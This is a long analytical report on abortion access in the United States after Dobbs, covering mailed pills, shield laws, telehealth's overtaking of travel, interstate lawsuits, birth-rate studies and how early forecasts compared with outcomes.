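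The ethnic gap is probably larger than it would be across all clinics, because people from heavily Hispanic El Paso would be more likely to go to New Mexico than to Kansas. The study also doesn't include anyone who got neither pills nor an appointment. The Guttmacher Institute lists poverty, disability and fear of repercussions among the reasons people can't travel, but travel records don't show how many people were unable to travel.

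## Records of pills sent by mail, before and under shield laws

Some people in ban states who couldn't travel got pills at home. In the first year after *Dobbs*, most of those pills came from suppliers outside the US health system, whose pills #WeCount and Guttmacher don't count. US clinicians began mailing pills under shield laws in mid-2023, and both counts now include those pills. By 2025, residents of ban states were getting more abortions this way than by traveling, unless a large share of the pills went unused.

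### Pills from outside the health system

Abigail Aiken of the University of Texas at Austin led the main study of the first period, published in the medical journal JAMA in March 2024. For *The Supply of Pill Packs for Self-managed Abortion Increased Substantially*, Aiken, Wells and colleagues asked as many informal suppliers as they could find for monthly totals from March to December 2022. The suppliers included volunteer networks, which often charged nothing, and overseas telemedicine services such as Aid Access, which asked for a donation of up to $100. Others were websites that sold pills for $39 to $470, generally without medical support.

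These suppliers sent an average of 1,407 pill packs a month to people in the United States before the ruling and 5,931 a month in the six months after it. Volunteer networks provided 51% of the later supply, overseas telemedicine services 37% and websites 11%, according to Healio's *Self-managed abortion medication distribution outside formal settings rose after Dobbs* (2024). After adding estimates for suppliers that had shared no data, the researchers put the six-month total at about 38,500 packs, compared with the roughly 10,700 they would have expected without *Dobbs*. They estimated the increase at 27,838 packs, and their model gave a 95% probability that the true number was between 26,374 and 29,175.

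Not everyone who receives pills takes them. Earlier research had found that 88% of people who got pills from telemedicine services used them, as did 97% of those who got them from volunteer networks. There was no such research on website customers, so the team assumed 86%, the lowest published rate they could find. After adjusting for these rates, the team estimated that there were 26,055 more self-managed abortions in six months than expected.

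The baseline for this estimate covers only March and April 2022. The team left out May and June because demand swung sharply after a draft of the ruling leaked in May. Two months are too few to show a trend, but supply rose so much that the baseline matters less than usual. If the expected number had been 50% higher, there would still have been about 22,500 extra packs. The usage rates are a bigger worry, because people who have just lost their local clinic may be more likely to order pills to keep in reserve. If a quarter of the extra packs went unused, the increase in abortions would be about 21,000.

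Two of the study's four authors work with suppliers or help people find them. Rebecca Gomperts founded Aid Access, and Elisa Wells co-directs Plan C, which publishes a list of pill sources. Those connections probably made the data easier to get, but the numbers depend on reports from organizations with an interest in the result.

The estimate is about 4,300 extra self-managed abortions a month. Bruenig's rough allowance in December 2022 was about 3,300, which was probably too low even though he had ignored both the baseline and unused pills.

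CNN (2024) compared the 26,000 with a fall of about 32,000 in abortions provided by clinicians over the same six months. The 32,000 was a net national change, so the comparison doesn't show that four fifths of the people who lost access to a clinic found pills. Over the full first year, the revised provider count showed almost no change. If informal suppliers kept up their late-2022 pace until June 2023, there would have been about 52,000 additional self-managed abortions that year, making the first-year increase in all abortions roughly 5%. The total therefore probably rose in the same year that published counts of legal abortions seemed to confirm forecasts of a decline.

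A national survey suggests a far larger increase, but new abortions can't account for most of it. According to ANSIRH, the share of women who had ever tried to end a pregnancy without medical help rose from about 5% before *Dobbs* to 7% after. The United States has roughly 65 million women aged 15 to 44, so two percentage points would mean more than a million additional people, about fifty times Aiken's six-month estimate. The survey counts herbs and other methods as well as pills, but much of the difference probably comes from sampling error or from people being more willing to report an attempt.

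Meanwhile, legal telehealth grew mostly in states that already permitted it. Brander, Nouhavandi and Thompson (2024), in *Online Medication Abortion Direct-to-Patient Fulfillment*, examined 87,942 prescriptions that one US online pharmacy filled in the year before *Dobbs* and the year after. Orders jumped after the draft opinion leaked and again after the ruling, but most of the pills went to states with supportive abortion policies.

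### What a shield law does

States ordinarily help enforce each other's laws by serving subpoenas, enforcing court judgments and handing over people accused of crimes. Watson (2026), in *Abortion Access Persists, but So Do the Threats*, explains that a shield law withdraws this help when the accusation concerns reproductive care that is legal where the clinician practices. The shield law also declares that the law of the clinician's state governs when two states' laws conflict.

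Shield laws work because some of the help states give each other is optional. The Constitution requires a state to hand over a person who has fled from another state, but a doctor who was in New York the whole time has not fled from Louisiana. States must generally honor each other's court judgments, but the Supreme Court has long recognized an exception for penalties.

The shield laws in California, Massachusetts and New York also cover medical licensing, malpractice insurance, the confidentiality of home addresses and what a pharmacy must print on a prescription label. A doctor who never appears in a Louisiana court could still have to stop practicing after losing a license or insurance.

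Louisiana can still indict a doctor protected by a shield law, and Texas can still fine her. She can be arrested if she travels to Louisiana or to another state willing to send her there, and Texas can collect from any property she has in Texas. The law mainly lets her keep working if she stays away. Patients face less risk because the bans penalize people who provide or help with an abortion, not the woman who has one, according to The Day's *Abortions outside medical system increased sharply after Roe fell*. A ban state therefore has trouble reaching its main legal targets.

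The legal argument depends on where a remote appointment takes place. Watson, who supports abortion rights, argues that telemedicine is a modern form of travel. In Watson's view, the patient goes to the clinician's state over the internet instead of by car, and a court that rejects this would limit the right to travel to people with the money and time for the physical trip. States with bans can reply that a Texan who talks to a doctor from her kitchen and takes the pills there has not left Texas, and that medical regulators usually treat the patient's location as the place of care. That reply is strong under ordinary medical regulation, but Watson has a point that accepting it would mostly burden people who can't afford to travel.

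By May 2024, California, Colorado, New York, Vermont and Washington had joined Massachusetts in extending shield laws to mailed pills, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Maine and Rhode Island later brought the number of states to eight.

For patients, the switch to US clinicians changed speed more than price. Aid Access had requested a $110 donation and accepted less (Aiken, Starling and colleagues, 2022, *Association of Texas Senate Bill 8 With Requests for Self-managed Medication Abortion*). Some shield-law services now charge $150 or less, and others use sliding scales that go down to $5, compared with about $500 for a medication abortion at a clinic (Weitz and Foster, 2026, *Price Is a Feature of Person-Centered Abortion Care*). Packages from India had taken two to four weeks to arrive, while those mailed within the United States usually take days. In early pregnancy, a delay of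 weeks may take a patient past the point at which pills are recommended.

### From 5% of abortions to 29%

Telehealth's share of all abortions provided by US clinicians rose from 5% in April 2022 to 9% in March 2023, before any clinician was mailing pills under a shield law. By December 2025 it was 29%, according to the Society of Family Planning.

Axios (2024) reported that about 8,000 people a month were having abortions under shield laws at the end of 2023, while Guttmacher gave a figure of nearly 6,000. Both figures come from #WeCount data, and the larger one probably includes states that allow abortion but restrict telehealth. By December 2025, the monthly total including those states was 14,870, or 54% of all telehealth abortions.

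These percentages imply about 27,500 telehealth abortions in December 2025, compared with about 4,100 in April 2022. Shield laws account for a little under two thirds of that growth. The rest, about 8,600 abortions a month, were in states where telehealth was already legal. Some of that growth would probably have happened without *Dobbs*, because the FDA had dropped its in-person rule before the ruling. *Distance to Care and Telehealth Abortion Demand After Dobbs* found that monthly telehealth requests doubled in 18 states where abortion remained legal, and that request rates were highest among people living farther from a clinic. In New York, California, Illinois and New Jersey, only 10% to 13% of abortions in 2025 were by telehealth, but the share was as high as 44% in some other states that permit it.

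Only about half of the pills mailed under shield laws go to states that ban abortion. The rest go to states with six-week limits and states that restrict telehealth but not abortion itself. Watson's 2024 figure of roughly 100,000 shield-law patients is higher than Guttmacher's largely because she includes states with early limits.

Part of the early growth came from Aid Access switching to US clinicians. At the end of 2022, overseas telemedicine services were sending about 2,200 packs a month to the United States. If all their customers had moved to shield-law clinicians, they would have made up a little over a quarter of the 8,000 a month that #WeCount recorded a year later, and about 15% of the 14,870 in December 2025.

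### When telehealth overtook travel

On October 22, 2026, JAMA Network Open published a research letter by Rachel Jones, Abigail Aiken and Isaac Maddow-Zimet comparing travel with telehealth among residents of the 13 states with total bans. The list differs slightly from the 13 at the end of 2022, since Indiana, for example, has joined and Wisconsin has left. Grossi gives the letter's figures for 2023 and 2025. The figures for 2024 come from an earlier Guttmacher report described in Fierce Healthcare's *Fewer patients traveled for abortions in 2025 as telehealth care increased*.

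| Year | Traveled to a clinic | Telehealth under shield laws | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89,620 | 24,460 | 114,080 |
| 2024 | 74,000 | 72,000 | 146,000 |
| 2025 | 64,590 | 90,460 | 155,050 |

Guttmacher's other estimates for these years differ slightly, but in all of them the two were about level in 2024 and telehealth was well ahead in 2025.

The increase from 2023 to 2024 looks steeper than it was because the 2023 telehealth figure covers only about half a year. A full year at the same pace would have totaled about 49,000. The table also omits people who got pills from overseas in the first half of 2023.

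Telehealth clearly accounted for most abortions in Alabama, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Texas. In the other seven states, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether it did. The six states form a continuous block across the South, and many people there have to cross at least one other ban state to reach a clinic. A distance model would predict this pattern if it included pills by mail as an alternative to driving.

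The 2025 telehealth figure is the least certain number in the table. A quarter of that year's monthly reports from online-only clinics were missing, so the researchers estimated them. Clinics that serve ban states were the least likely to report. But the telehealth figure would have to be 40% too high for travel to have equaled it, so the finding that telehealth had overtaken travel is fairly secure.

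### Pills sent and pills taken

Both counts include pills that patients never took. Some people change their minds, miscarry before the package arrives, or find out they weren't pregnant. Others order from more than one clinician in case one package doesn't come.

Aiken and colleagues assumed that between 3% and 14% of packs from informal suppliers went unused. If the same were true of telehealth packs, the roughly 315,000 telehealth abortions in #WeCount's 2025 total would include between 9,500 and 44,000 that never happened. #WeCount's total rose by only about 18,000 from 2024 to 2025, so even a moderate change in how many people order pills in reserve could create or hide an increase of that size.

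Those rates may not apply to pills mailed by US clinicians. A patient who waits three weeks for a package has more time to find another way to end the pregnancy than one who waits three days, so use could be higher under shield laws. But some people now order pills before they are pregnant because they live in a ban state. Guttmacher asks providers to leave those orders out, but providers can do so only when they know about them.

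### How much telehealth replaced and how much it added

Between 2023 and 2025, telehealth abortions among residents of ban states increased by 66,000, while trips to clinics fell by about 25,000. If a telehealth abortion replaced every lost trip, these replacements would account for 38% of the telehealth growth. From 2024 to 2025, telehealth abortions rose by about 19,000 and trips fell by 12,000, so replacements could account for nearly two thirds of the growth. The researchers think the rest of the telehealth growth may include people who could not otherwise have gotten an abortion.

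Some of the remainder must have replaced pills from other sources. A rough calculation for 2025 can allow for that by applying the 88% usage rate for telemedicine services and assuming that shield-law clinicians replaced the whole overseas telemedicine supply of late 2022.

| | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Telehealth abortions recorded among residents of ban states | 90,460 |
| Pills not taken, at 12% | −10,900 |
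| Trips replaced (the fall in travel since 2023) | −25,000 |
| Overseas telemedicine abortions replaced | −23,300 |
| Remainder | about 31,000 |

The remainder is an estimate of abortions that would not have happened without shield laws, and it could easily be much too high or too low. The overseas figure covers the whole country, so subtracting all of it exaggerates the replacement in ban states. Without that subtraction, the remainder would be about 55,000. But volunteer networks were sending more pills than the telemedicine services, and if many of their users also switched to US clinicians, the remainder could be very small. Without telehealth, travel might also have risen, in which case pills replaced more than 25,000 trips, or it might have fallen anyway as donations declined and Florida stopped being an option.

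Evidence about the patients suggests that telehealth reached many people who would not have traveled. I.M. Matters (2025) summarized a study of 118,338 pill packs that Aid Access sent over 15 months under shield laws. The adjusted rate per resident was about three times as high in states with near-total bans as in states where abortion was not banned. It was also higher in counties that were poorer or farther from a clinic, where people are least likely to afford a long trip.

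The comparison of telehealth patients with patients at one Kansas clinic supports the same conclusion. Among Texans, 61% of the telehealth patients were less than six weeks pregnant, compared with 27% of the clinic patients. Telehealth patients were also more likely to have no children (44% compared with 15%), though this information was missing for more than half of the clinic patients. Texans outside metropolitan areas had about twice the odds of using telehealth as those in the largest cities. These differences alone don't prove that the telehealth patients would have stayed home without telehealth, because some may have been able to travel but preferred not to.

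Myers and colleagues found that abortions among residents of ban states fell 32% between 2020 and 2023, but their count left out mailed pills. Combined with the 2023 travel figure, that fall implies that these residents had roughly 130,000 abortions in 2020. Counting both travel and mailed pills, the total for 2025 was 155,050, or about 144,000 if 12% of the pills went unused. Some of the increase is only apparent, because the 2020 figure omits pills from overseas and the lists of states don't match exactly. Demand had probably grown as well. Even so, the gap that opened when clinics closed seems to have largely disappeared from the records by 2025, which would have surprised almost every forecaster who wrote before the ruling.

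### Prosecutions and extradition requests

The first major test of a telehealth shield law involves Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor. A Louisiana grand jury indicted her for sending pills to a patient there, on a charge that carries one to five years in jail. In a separate case, a Texas court ordered her to pay $113,000 and stop mailing pills to Texans. New York has refused to extradite her or enforce the judgment.

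Louisiana also sought to extradite a California doctor, but Governor Gavin Newsom refused. California law leaves that decision to the governor, which worried supporters of the shield law because the Republican candidate to succeed Newsom had promised to honor such requests. *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* (Fortiér, 2026) described a bill that would have required governors to refuse them. Newsom vetoed it (Henderson, 2026, *At Least 6 Hospitals Have Caved to Trump Shakedown on Trans Kids*). Telehealth services are less secure when they depend on a governor's discretion rather than a statute, even if the number of pills mailed today is the same.

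On November 20, 2026, the outgoing Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, dropped two lawsuits over mailed pills, and his successor, Nathan Johnson, has vowed not to continue the practice, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026). The suits concerned one provider in Delaware and two in California (Bouthier, *Texas drops suit against Delaware reproductive care provider*, 2026). Texas is the largest state with an abortion ban, so its decision affects how much pressure clinicians will face, though a later attorney general could resume such suits.

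### The suit between states and the federal review

On September 30, 2026, Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana directly asked the US Supreme Court for permission to sue California, Massachusetts and New York over their shield laws, arguing that these laws undermine the plaintiffs' bans and sovereignty. The Court mostly hears appeals, but it can take a dispute between states directly if five justices agree. Henderson (2026), in *Three States Try Express Lane to Supreme Court Over ‘Shield’ Laws*, reported that the plaintiffs compared the pills with fentanyl and anthrax, saying that they could sue to stop another state from facilitating shipments of those.

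Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told the Associated Press that no state had previously sued another over the validity of a shield law. According to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026), she thought the case would have been stronger if the plaintiffs had first asked the highest court of one of the other states to make its officials cooperate. Rachel Rebouché, one of the scholars who anticipated the conflict in 2022, was surprised that such a suit had taken this long.

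The three defendant states responded on November 30. In *Brief in Opposition*, Bonta, Harbourt and colleagues (2026) argue that other courts can hear the dispute, that the claims have no merit, and that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the shield laws caused the harm they allege. Some pills would reach Louisiana even without the shield laws, because informal suppliers were already sending thousands of packs a month before any clinician relied on one. But the number of pills grew so much after July 2023 that it would be hard to argue that the laws made no difference. At the start of December, the court had not decided whether to take the case.

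On the day they went to the Supreme Court, the same three states sued about 30 providers in a federal court in Louisiana, accusing them of false advertising and other misconduct. Louisiana is separately suing the FDA over its decision to let pills be mailed. In September, a panel of federal appeals judges questioned whether the state had standing to sue, according to the Associated Press. The Supreme Court has kept the current rules in place while the case continues.

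The FDA's review could have a broader effect than any of these suits, because a renewed in-person requirement would also apply in states where abortion is legal. The agency expects to finish its safety study by mid-December 2026 and report by March 2027, and it will decide on new restrictions only after that, according to ABC News' *FDA says its review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (2026). It isn't clear who will make that decision, because the White House withdrew its nominee to lead the agency in November, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Crisis Pregnancy Center Cost a Woman Her Fallopian Tubes*.

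Telehealth providers told Wells in June that they could adapt to whatever the courts decided. One option is to prescribe misoprostol alone, though the three states' September complaints target that drug too. If shield laws fell, some patients would also go back to overseas suppliers and volunteer networks. In late 2022, those sources sent 5,931 packs a month to the whole country, about 40% of what US clinicians mailed under shield laws in December 2025. They might expand again, but they would have to send far more than they did in 2022 to replace the shield-law shipments.

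## Birth records and the people who did not get an abortion

In 2024, births in ban states were still about 1.8% above the level expected without the bans, according to Myers and colleagues, which indicates that mailed pills had not fully made up for the closed clinics. The excess suggests roughly one in eight people there who wanted an abortion gave birth instead, though published estimates of the share who did not get one range from 3% to a quarter.

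### What births show that provider counts miss

Provider counts miss a Texan who takes pills that a friend brought from Mexico. They also miss a Texan who wanted an abortion and never got one, but the state registers her baby's birth. Births therefore reflect the combined effect of every workaround, including those nobody counts, though they don't show which ones people used. If a ban also makes people more careful about contraception, the rise in births will understate how many people couldn't get an abortion.

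It is hard to estimate how many births there would have been without the bans. By 2023, births had fallen by 4.0% in states that protect abortion rights and risen by 0.6% in states with bans, so the simplest difference-in-differences estimate of the bans' effect is 4.6 percentage points. That is about twice what Myers and colleagues found with better controls.

Dench, Pineda-Torres and Myers (2024), in *The Effects of Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans on Fertility*, refined the comparison by using synthetic difference-in-differences:

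effect = (B after − B before) − (C after − C before)

The method compares the birth rate in the ban states with a weighted average of the rates in the comparison states. It picks the weights so that the two moved in parallel before the bans. It also gives little weight to earlier years that look unlike the period after the ruling, such as a pandemic year. To use invented figures, if the rate in the ban states goes from 58.0 to 58.2 births per 1,000 women while the comparison average goes from 55.0 to 54.0, the estimated effect is 1.2 births per 1,000 women, even though the rate in the ban states rose by only 0.2.

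The team published its analysis plan in October 2023, before the government released birth data for the second quarter of that year. This makes it less likely that they chose a method because of the results it produced.

### How much births rose

In the first half of 2023, births in the twelve ban states other than Texas were 2.3% higher than they would have been without the bans, or 2.7% higher with Texas included. Dench and colleagues calculated both figures because Texas's six-week ban was already raising births before *Dobbs*. From April to December 2022, Texas had 9,799 more births than expected, a rise of about 3%, according to Popular Science's *Texas saw a jump in its birth rate after banning most abortions*.

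The result has held up beyond the first six months of provisional data, which were a thin basis for a national conclusion. *An Averaging Alternative to Pre-Trend Testing* (2026), a statistical methods paper that uses the bans as a test case, extended the analysis to all of 2023 and found a 2.2% rise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.6%. Changing the baseline year barely affects the estimate but does affect its precision, and the interval includes zero when the baseline is 2019 or 2020 alone.

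Bell, Gemmill and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *US Abortion Bans and Fertility*, published in JAMA. They used birth certificates from 2012 to 2023 and a Bayesian model to estimate how many births each state would have had without a ban. In 14 states with total or six-week bans, there were 60.55 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, compared with an expected 59.54. That is 1.7% more than expected, or 22,180 additional births, and the model gave a 95% probability that the true increase was between 0.75% and 2.78%. This range overlaps heavily with the other studies' intervals, so the estimates don't conflict.

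The estimates from the JAMA study and from Dench and colleagues may still differ for the states outside Texas. Texas accounted for about three quarters of the additional births in the JAMA study, according to the television station KION, leaving about 5,500 for the other 13 states combined. A 2.3% rise in the twelve ban states outside Texas would be roughly 12,000 births a year. One possible reason for the gap is that Dench and colleagues compared the ban states only with states that protect abortion rights, where easier access may have reduced births.

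### The effect of distance and of the ban itself

In county data, births rose far more in Houston than in El Paso, as Myers told Groch-Begley (2025) in *Abortion and Economic Policy, Part III*. Both cities are under Texas's ban, but El Paso is next to New Mexico, where abortion is legal.

The pattern holds across the ban states. Between 2021 and 2023, in counties where the drive to a clinic grew by less than 10 miles, births rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to counties in states without bans. Where the drive grew by more than 200 miles, they rose by 4.9 points. Myers and colleagues also estimated the effect of distance by comparing only counties in the same state, and got a similar result. A recession or a fall in births elsewhere in the country can't explain differences within a state, such as the gap between Houston and El Paso.

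The paper's revised estimates are for a county that was 50 miles from a clinic before *Dobbs*. A ban raises births there by 0.8% to 1.0% if the distance stays the same, and by 2.1% to 2.2% if it grows to 300 miles, as it did for the average resident of a ban state. In the March 2025 version, the figure for 300 miles was 2.8%.

At 300 miles, about two fifths of the effect comes from the ban itself rather than the longer drive. Myers and colleagues suggest this may be because people are confused about the law or afraid of it. The ban's own effect is less certain than the effect of distance. Everyone in a state lives under the same ban, so its effect can be measured only by comparing ban states with other states, which were also changing.

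They also found that six-week limits raise births nearly as much as total bans do, which supports studies that pool the two. Scarce appointments had a smaller effect on births. In December 2022, for example, both clinics in Wichita, the nearest city with a clinic for much of Oklahoma and northern Texas, told callers they had no appointments. When no clinic in the nearest city had appointments, births rose by a further 0.4%, but the estimate fell by half and lost statistical significance when the researchers compared only counties within the same state.

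Some state results suggest that mailed pills limited the rise in births. Dench and colleagues found that births rose by less than the increase in driving distance would predict in Arkansas, Louisiana and Oklahoma, which were among the states with the largest increases in requests to Aid Access. In Kentucky and West Virginia, births rose by more than twice the predicted amount. The nearest clinic for most Kentuckians, in southern Ohio, had no appointments in December 2022. With so few states, either pattern could be due to chance.

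### Which women had the additional births

The March 2025 version of the county study has the most detailed results by group. They show the effect of a ban that lengthens the drive from 50 to 300 miles.

| Women | Rise in births |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 3.8% |
| Black | 3.2% |
| White | 2.0% |
| High school education or less | 3.1% |
| Some college | 3.6% |
| College degree | 1.3% |
| Unmarried | 3.5% |
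| Married | 1.8% |

The figure for all women in that version was 2.8%, so the later revision probably lowers these numbers as well. The ranking is likely to hold, because other studies find a similar one. Bell and colleagues estimated rises of 2.4% among women covered by Medicaid and about 2% among women from racial minorities, compared with 1.7% overall. Dench and colleagues found the largest increase among Hispanic women, at 4.7%.

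In Texas, fertility rose most among Hispanic women after the six-week ban and fell slightly among Black and white women, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). These are simple year-to-year changes. Fertility among Black and white women might have fallen further without the ban, so the declines don't show that the ban had no effect on them.

Before *Dobbs*, longer drives had affected women aged 15 to 24 more than older women. Unexpectedly, Dench and colleagues found no clear rise in births among those aged 15 to 19 in early 2023. The county study found a 3.4% rise in that age group, about the same as for women in their twenties. Dench and colleagues suggest that younger women may be better at finding pills online, which is plausible, but neither study has data on who ordered them.

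A ban can raise births by a larger percentage in one group than in another even if it stops the same share of abortions in both. If one group has 30 abortions for every 100 births, another has 10, and a ban prevents a tenth of the abortions in each, births rise by up to 3% in the first group and up to 1% in the second. College graduates may therefore differ from other women partly because they have fewer unwanted pregnancies and partly because they can more easily afford to travel. The table still shows where the additional births occurred.

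### From extra births to prevented abortions

Converting a rise in births into a share of wanted abortions requires knowing how many abortions there were per 100 births in the ban states. Published figures allow a fair estimate.

Dench and colleagues estimate that the bans led to about 32,000 extra births a year, equal to 23% of the abortions that residents of ban states obtained in 2020, which implies a total of about 139,000 abortions. Based on population figures from Myers and colleagues, about 15.7 million of the roughly 65 million American women of childbearing age, or 24%, live in the ban states. They would have about 937,000 births a year at the rate Bell and colleagues expected, 59.54 births per 1,000 women. These totals imply almost 15 abortions for every 100 births.

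A 2.2% rise in births means 2.2 extra births for every 100. Dividing 2.2 by 15 gives 15%, so about one in seven people who would have had an abortion gave birth instead. The other estimates convert in the same way:

| Estimate | Rise in births | Share of 2020 abortions that became births |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no change in distance | 0.8–1.0% | 5–7% |
| Bell and colleagues, total and six-week bans | 1.7% | 11% |
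| Myers and colleagues, births in 2024 | 1.8% | 12% |
| Myers and colleagues, drive grows from 50 to 300 miles | 2.1–2.2% | 14–15% |
| Dench and colleagues, including Texas | 2.7% | 18% |

These shares are somewhat too high if the number of people wanting an abortion has grown since 2020. If it grew by 12%, as abortions among residents did in hostile states that still allowed abortion, the 15% becomes 13%. But some people who couldn't get an abortion will have miscarried, so the share who went without an abortion is a little higher than the share who gave birth.

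Texas is the reason the table doesn't reproduce the 23% that Dench and colleagues calculated from their own data. Their average of 2.7% gives every state the same weight, but Texas accounts for more than half of the 32,000 extra births. It has nearly 400,000 births a year, and they estimate that births there rose 5%, or by about 19,000. Without Texas, their share of prevented abortions falls from 23% to 18%.

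*Projected Health Outcomes Associated With 3 US Supreme Court Decisions in 2022* used driving distance to estimate that bans in the 13 states that had them in March 2023 would lead to 30,440 fewer abortions a year, about 22% of the 2020 number. A 2.2% rise in births, which is about 21,000 births, gives a similar result. Myers found with data from before *Dobbs* that about three quarters of the people who don't reach a clinic give birth. If that share still applied, 21,000 births would correspond to about 28,000 people who didn't reach one.

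### Why estimates run from 3% to a quarter

The share Myers gave Groch-Begley in June 2025, roughly one in four, is closer to the 23% from early 2023 than to the figure of about 15% implied by her later work with county data. Part of the difference may be that she was counting a broader group. If the 15% who give birth are three quarters of those who can't get an abortion from a clinician, the whole group is 20%. The other 5% would include people who ended their pregnancies with pills from informal suppliers, who may or may not count as going without an abortion, depending on the definition.

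Foster's "low single digits" probably reflects a survey she led. Her team questioned 855 people from 14 states with near-total bans between 2022 and 2024. Among those who contacted a clinic or call center after the ban, 81% traveled to another state for an abortion and 3% carried the pregnancy to term, according to UCSF's *How State Bans Increase Costs and Delay Abortion Care* (2025). For people who got an abortion, the bans lengthened the average journey from 2.8 hours to 11.3 and raised the share of abortions in the second trimester from 8% to 17%.

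The 3% leaves out people who never contacted a clinic, who are the most likely to have given up. A modest number of them would be enough to reconcile the survey with the birth records. If about 12 of every 100 people who wanted an abortion never called a clinic and then gave birth, and 3% of the remaining 88 also gave birth, the total would be about 15%. The number who never called would have to be larger than 12, because some people skipped the clinics after ordering pills online. Foster's figure is a reasonable estimate for people who look for a clinic, but too low for all people in ban states who want an abortion.

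David Cohen and Carole Joffe give an intermediate range, writing in Ms. Magazine that a recent study found that "between 3 and 11 percent" of those wanting an abortion after *Dobbs* couldn't get one. They don't name the study or say whether the percentages refer to the ban states or the whole country. The difference matters a great deal, because the 32,000 extra births are about 23% of the abortions in ban states but only 3% of the national number with those 32,000 added. That 3% matches the bottom of the range, and the JAMA study's 1.7% implies 11% for states with bans, which matches the top, but both matches may be coincidences.

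Journalists have confused the two denominators. In the CNN story *Births have increased in states with abortion bans, research finds*, McPhillips applied the result to "nearly a quarter of people seeking an abortion in the United States." Clinicians provided about 1.03 million abortions in 2023. If a quarter of all people seeking an abortion had gone without, they would have numbered about 340,000, more than ten times the number of extra births.

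| Estimate | Share of whom | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 25%, Myers | People in ban states who want an abortion | Not getting one |
| 23%, Dench and colleagues | Residents of ban states who had abortions in 2020 | Extra births |
| 3%, UCSF | People who contacted a clinic or call center after a ban | Carrying to term |
| 3–11%, Ms. Magazine | "Those wanting an abortion after Dobbs" | Unable to get one |

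Different denominators account for most, but not all, of the gap between 3% and a quarter. Estimates from birth studies that cover everyone in the ban states still range from 11% to 23%, depending mainly on how much births rose in Texas and which states serve as the comparison.

### More pills, but about as many extra births

When the first birth estimates came out, Dench, Pineda-Torres and Myers wrote in *A detailed study following key US Supreme Court ruling* that changes in sexual behavior and access to self-managed abortion might begin to reduce the bans' effect on births, but that ban states might also succeed in limiting travel and pills. The effect rose from 0.89 births per 1,000 women in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.25 in the second, then fell to 0.60 in the third. This was an early hint of a decline, though the differences were within the margin of error.

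The bans' effect on births changed little after US clinicians began mailing pills under shield laws. Myers and colleagues estimated that the bans raised births by 1.9% in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024. The revised version of their paper again reports no evidence that the effect has diminished.

This is harder to explain than it seems. Most abortions happen seven or eight months before the birth that would otherwise have followed, so births in 2024 reflect abortion access from about May 2023 to May 2024. In that time, clinicians mailed pills to roughly 50,000 residents of ban states. If 88% took them, as in earlier research on telemedicine, and a quarter of those people would otherwise have given birth, there would have been about 11,000 fewer births, and the bans' effect would have dropped to about 0.7%.

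Myers and colleagues conclude that the pills mainly went to people who would have traveled anyway. This is possible. Residents of ban states made about 16,000 fewer trips in 2024 than in 2023, and overseas telemedicine services had been sending about 26,000 packs a year to the whole country before shield-law clinicians took over much of that business. Together these could account for most of the 50,000. But the researchers inferred what patients would have done from the steady birth estimate and did not observe it directly. Evidence that telehealth patients tend to live in poorer and more remote counties counts against their conclusion.

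Rising demand may explain as much as substitution does. Fierce Healthcare reported 74,000 trips and 72,000 telehealth abortions for residents of ban states in 2024. After allowing for unused pills, that is about 137,000 abortions, almost the same as in 2020. But between 2020 and 2023, abortions among residents rose by 12% in the hostile states that still allowed them and by 20% in protective states. If demand in the ban states grew at similar rates, 18,000 to 29,000 people went without an abortion from a US clinician in 2024. A 1.8% rise in births is about 17,000 births. On this reading, births could rise even though pills brought the number of abortions back to its old level, because the number of people wanting one kept rising.

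The growth rates are the weak point because some of the 20% growth came from cheaper and easier access after *Dobbs*, and there is no way to know whether ban states would have shared it. The same problem affects the birth estimates. If telehealth lowered births in New York as well as in Louisiana, the gap in births between the two states could stay the same while fewer people in Louisiana went without an abortion.

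State records reported by Fortune (2024) show that in the second half of 2023, Louisiana residents were getting just under 700 abortions a month, compared with 635 in 2020, and West Virginia residents were getting nearly 220, compared with about 140. Oklahoma residents were still getting about a third fewer than in 2020. These comparisons again overstate the recovery, because the 2020 counts omit pills from overseas and the 2023 counts include pills that were never used.

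The 2024 birth estimate is also too imprecise to rule out some decline. Its confidence interval is considerably wider than the one for 2023, and it relies on provisional birth counts. The effect of distance had already weakened by 2023. Lengthening the drive from 0 to 100 miles raised births by 0.8%, compared with 2.2% in the decade before *Dobbs*. Myers and colleagues attribute this weakening to the wider availability of medication abortion. Some of the adaptation may therefore have happened before the first birth estimate, leaving less for shield laws to add. AJMC (2026), a health care news site, reported that a newer study by the economist Springer also finds a modest rise in births and suggests that better access to contraception and abortion pills partly offset the bans.

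Births in 2025 and 2026 should provide a much stronger test, but none of these estimates covers them. According to the rough calculation for telehealth in 2025, about 31,000 abortions would not have happened without shield laws, which is more than the entire rise in births in 2024. If most of the people who had them would otherwise have given birth, and demand has stopped growing, the effect on births should largely disappear.

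Foster, whose estimate is the lowest, isn't confident that it will. When the Guttmacher Institute reported in September 2025 that fewer people were traveling, she told Lee that pills might explain the decline, but that some people might be neither getting pills nor traveling (*For the First Time Since Roe v. Wade Was Overturned, Abortions Appear*, 2025).

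## Forecasts beside outcomes, and where the errors came from

The most quoted forecast, a 14% fall in legal abortions nationwide, was the least accurate, while Joyce's forecast of births came close. Brackets in the table show how many bans a forecaster assumed, where that was more than the thirteen in force at the end of 2022.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions nationwide | The New York Times | At least 14% fewer (22 bans) | 11% more in 2023 than in 2020, 21% more in 2025 |
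| Abortions among residents of ban states | Myers | 21% prevented | 32% fewer in 2023 than in 2020, without mailed pills |
| Births in ban states | Joyce | 1–2% more | 1.7–2.7% more |
| Births where the drive got longer | Myers | 3.4% more (25 bans) | 2.1–2.2% more when the drive grows from 50 to 300 miles |
| Share giving birth for lack of an abortion | Foster | About 25% (half the states) | 11–23% |
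| Share unable to reach a clinic | Myers | About 25% (24 bans) | A fifth to a quarter, by her own later estimates |

The lowest outcomes for births (1.7% and 11%) come from a study that also covers six-week states.

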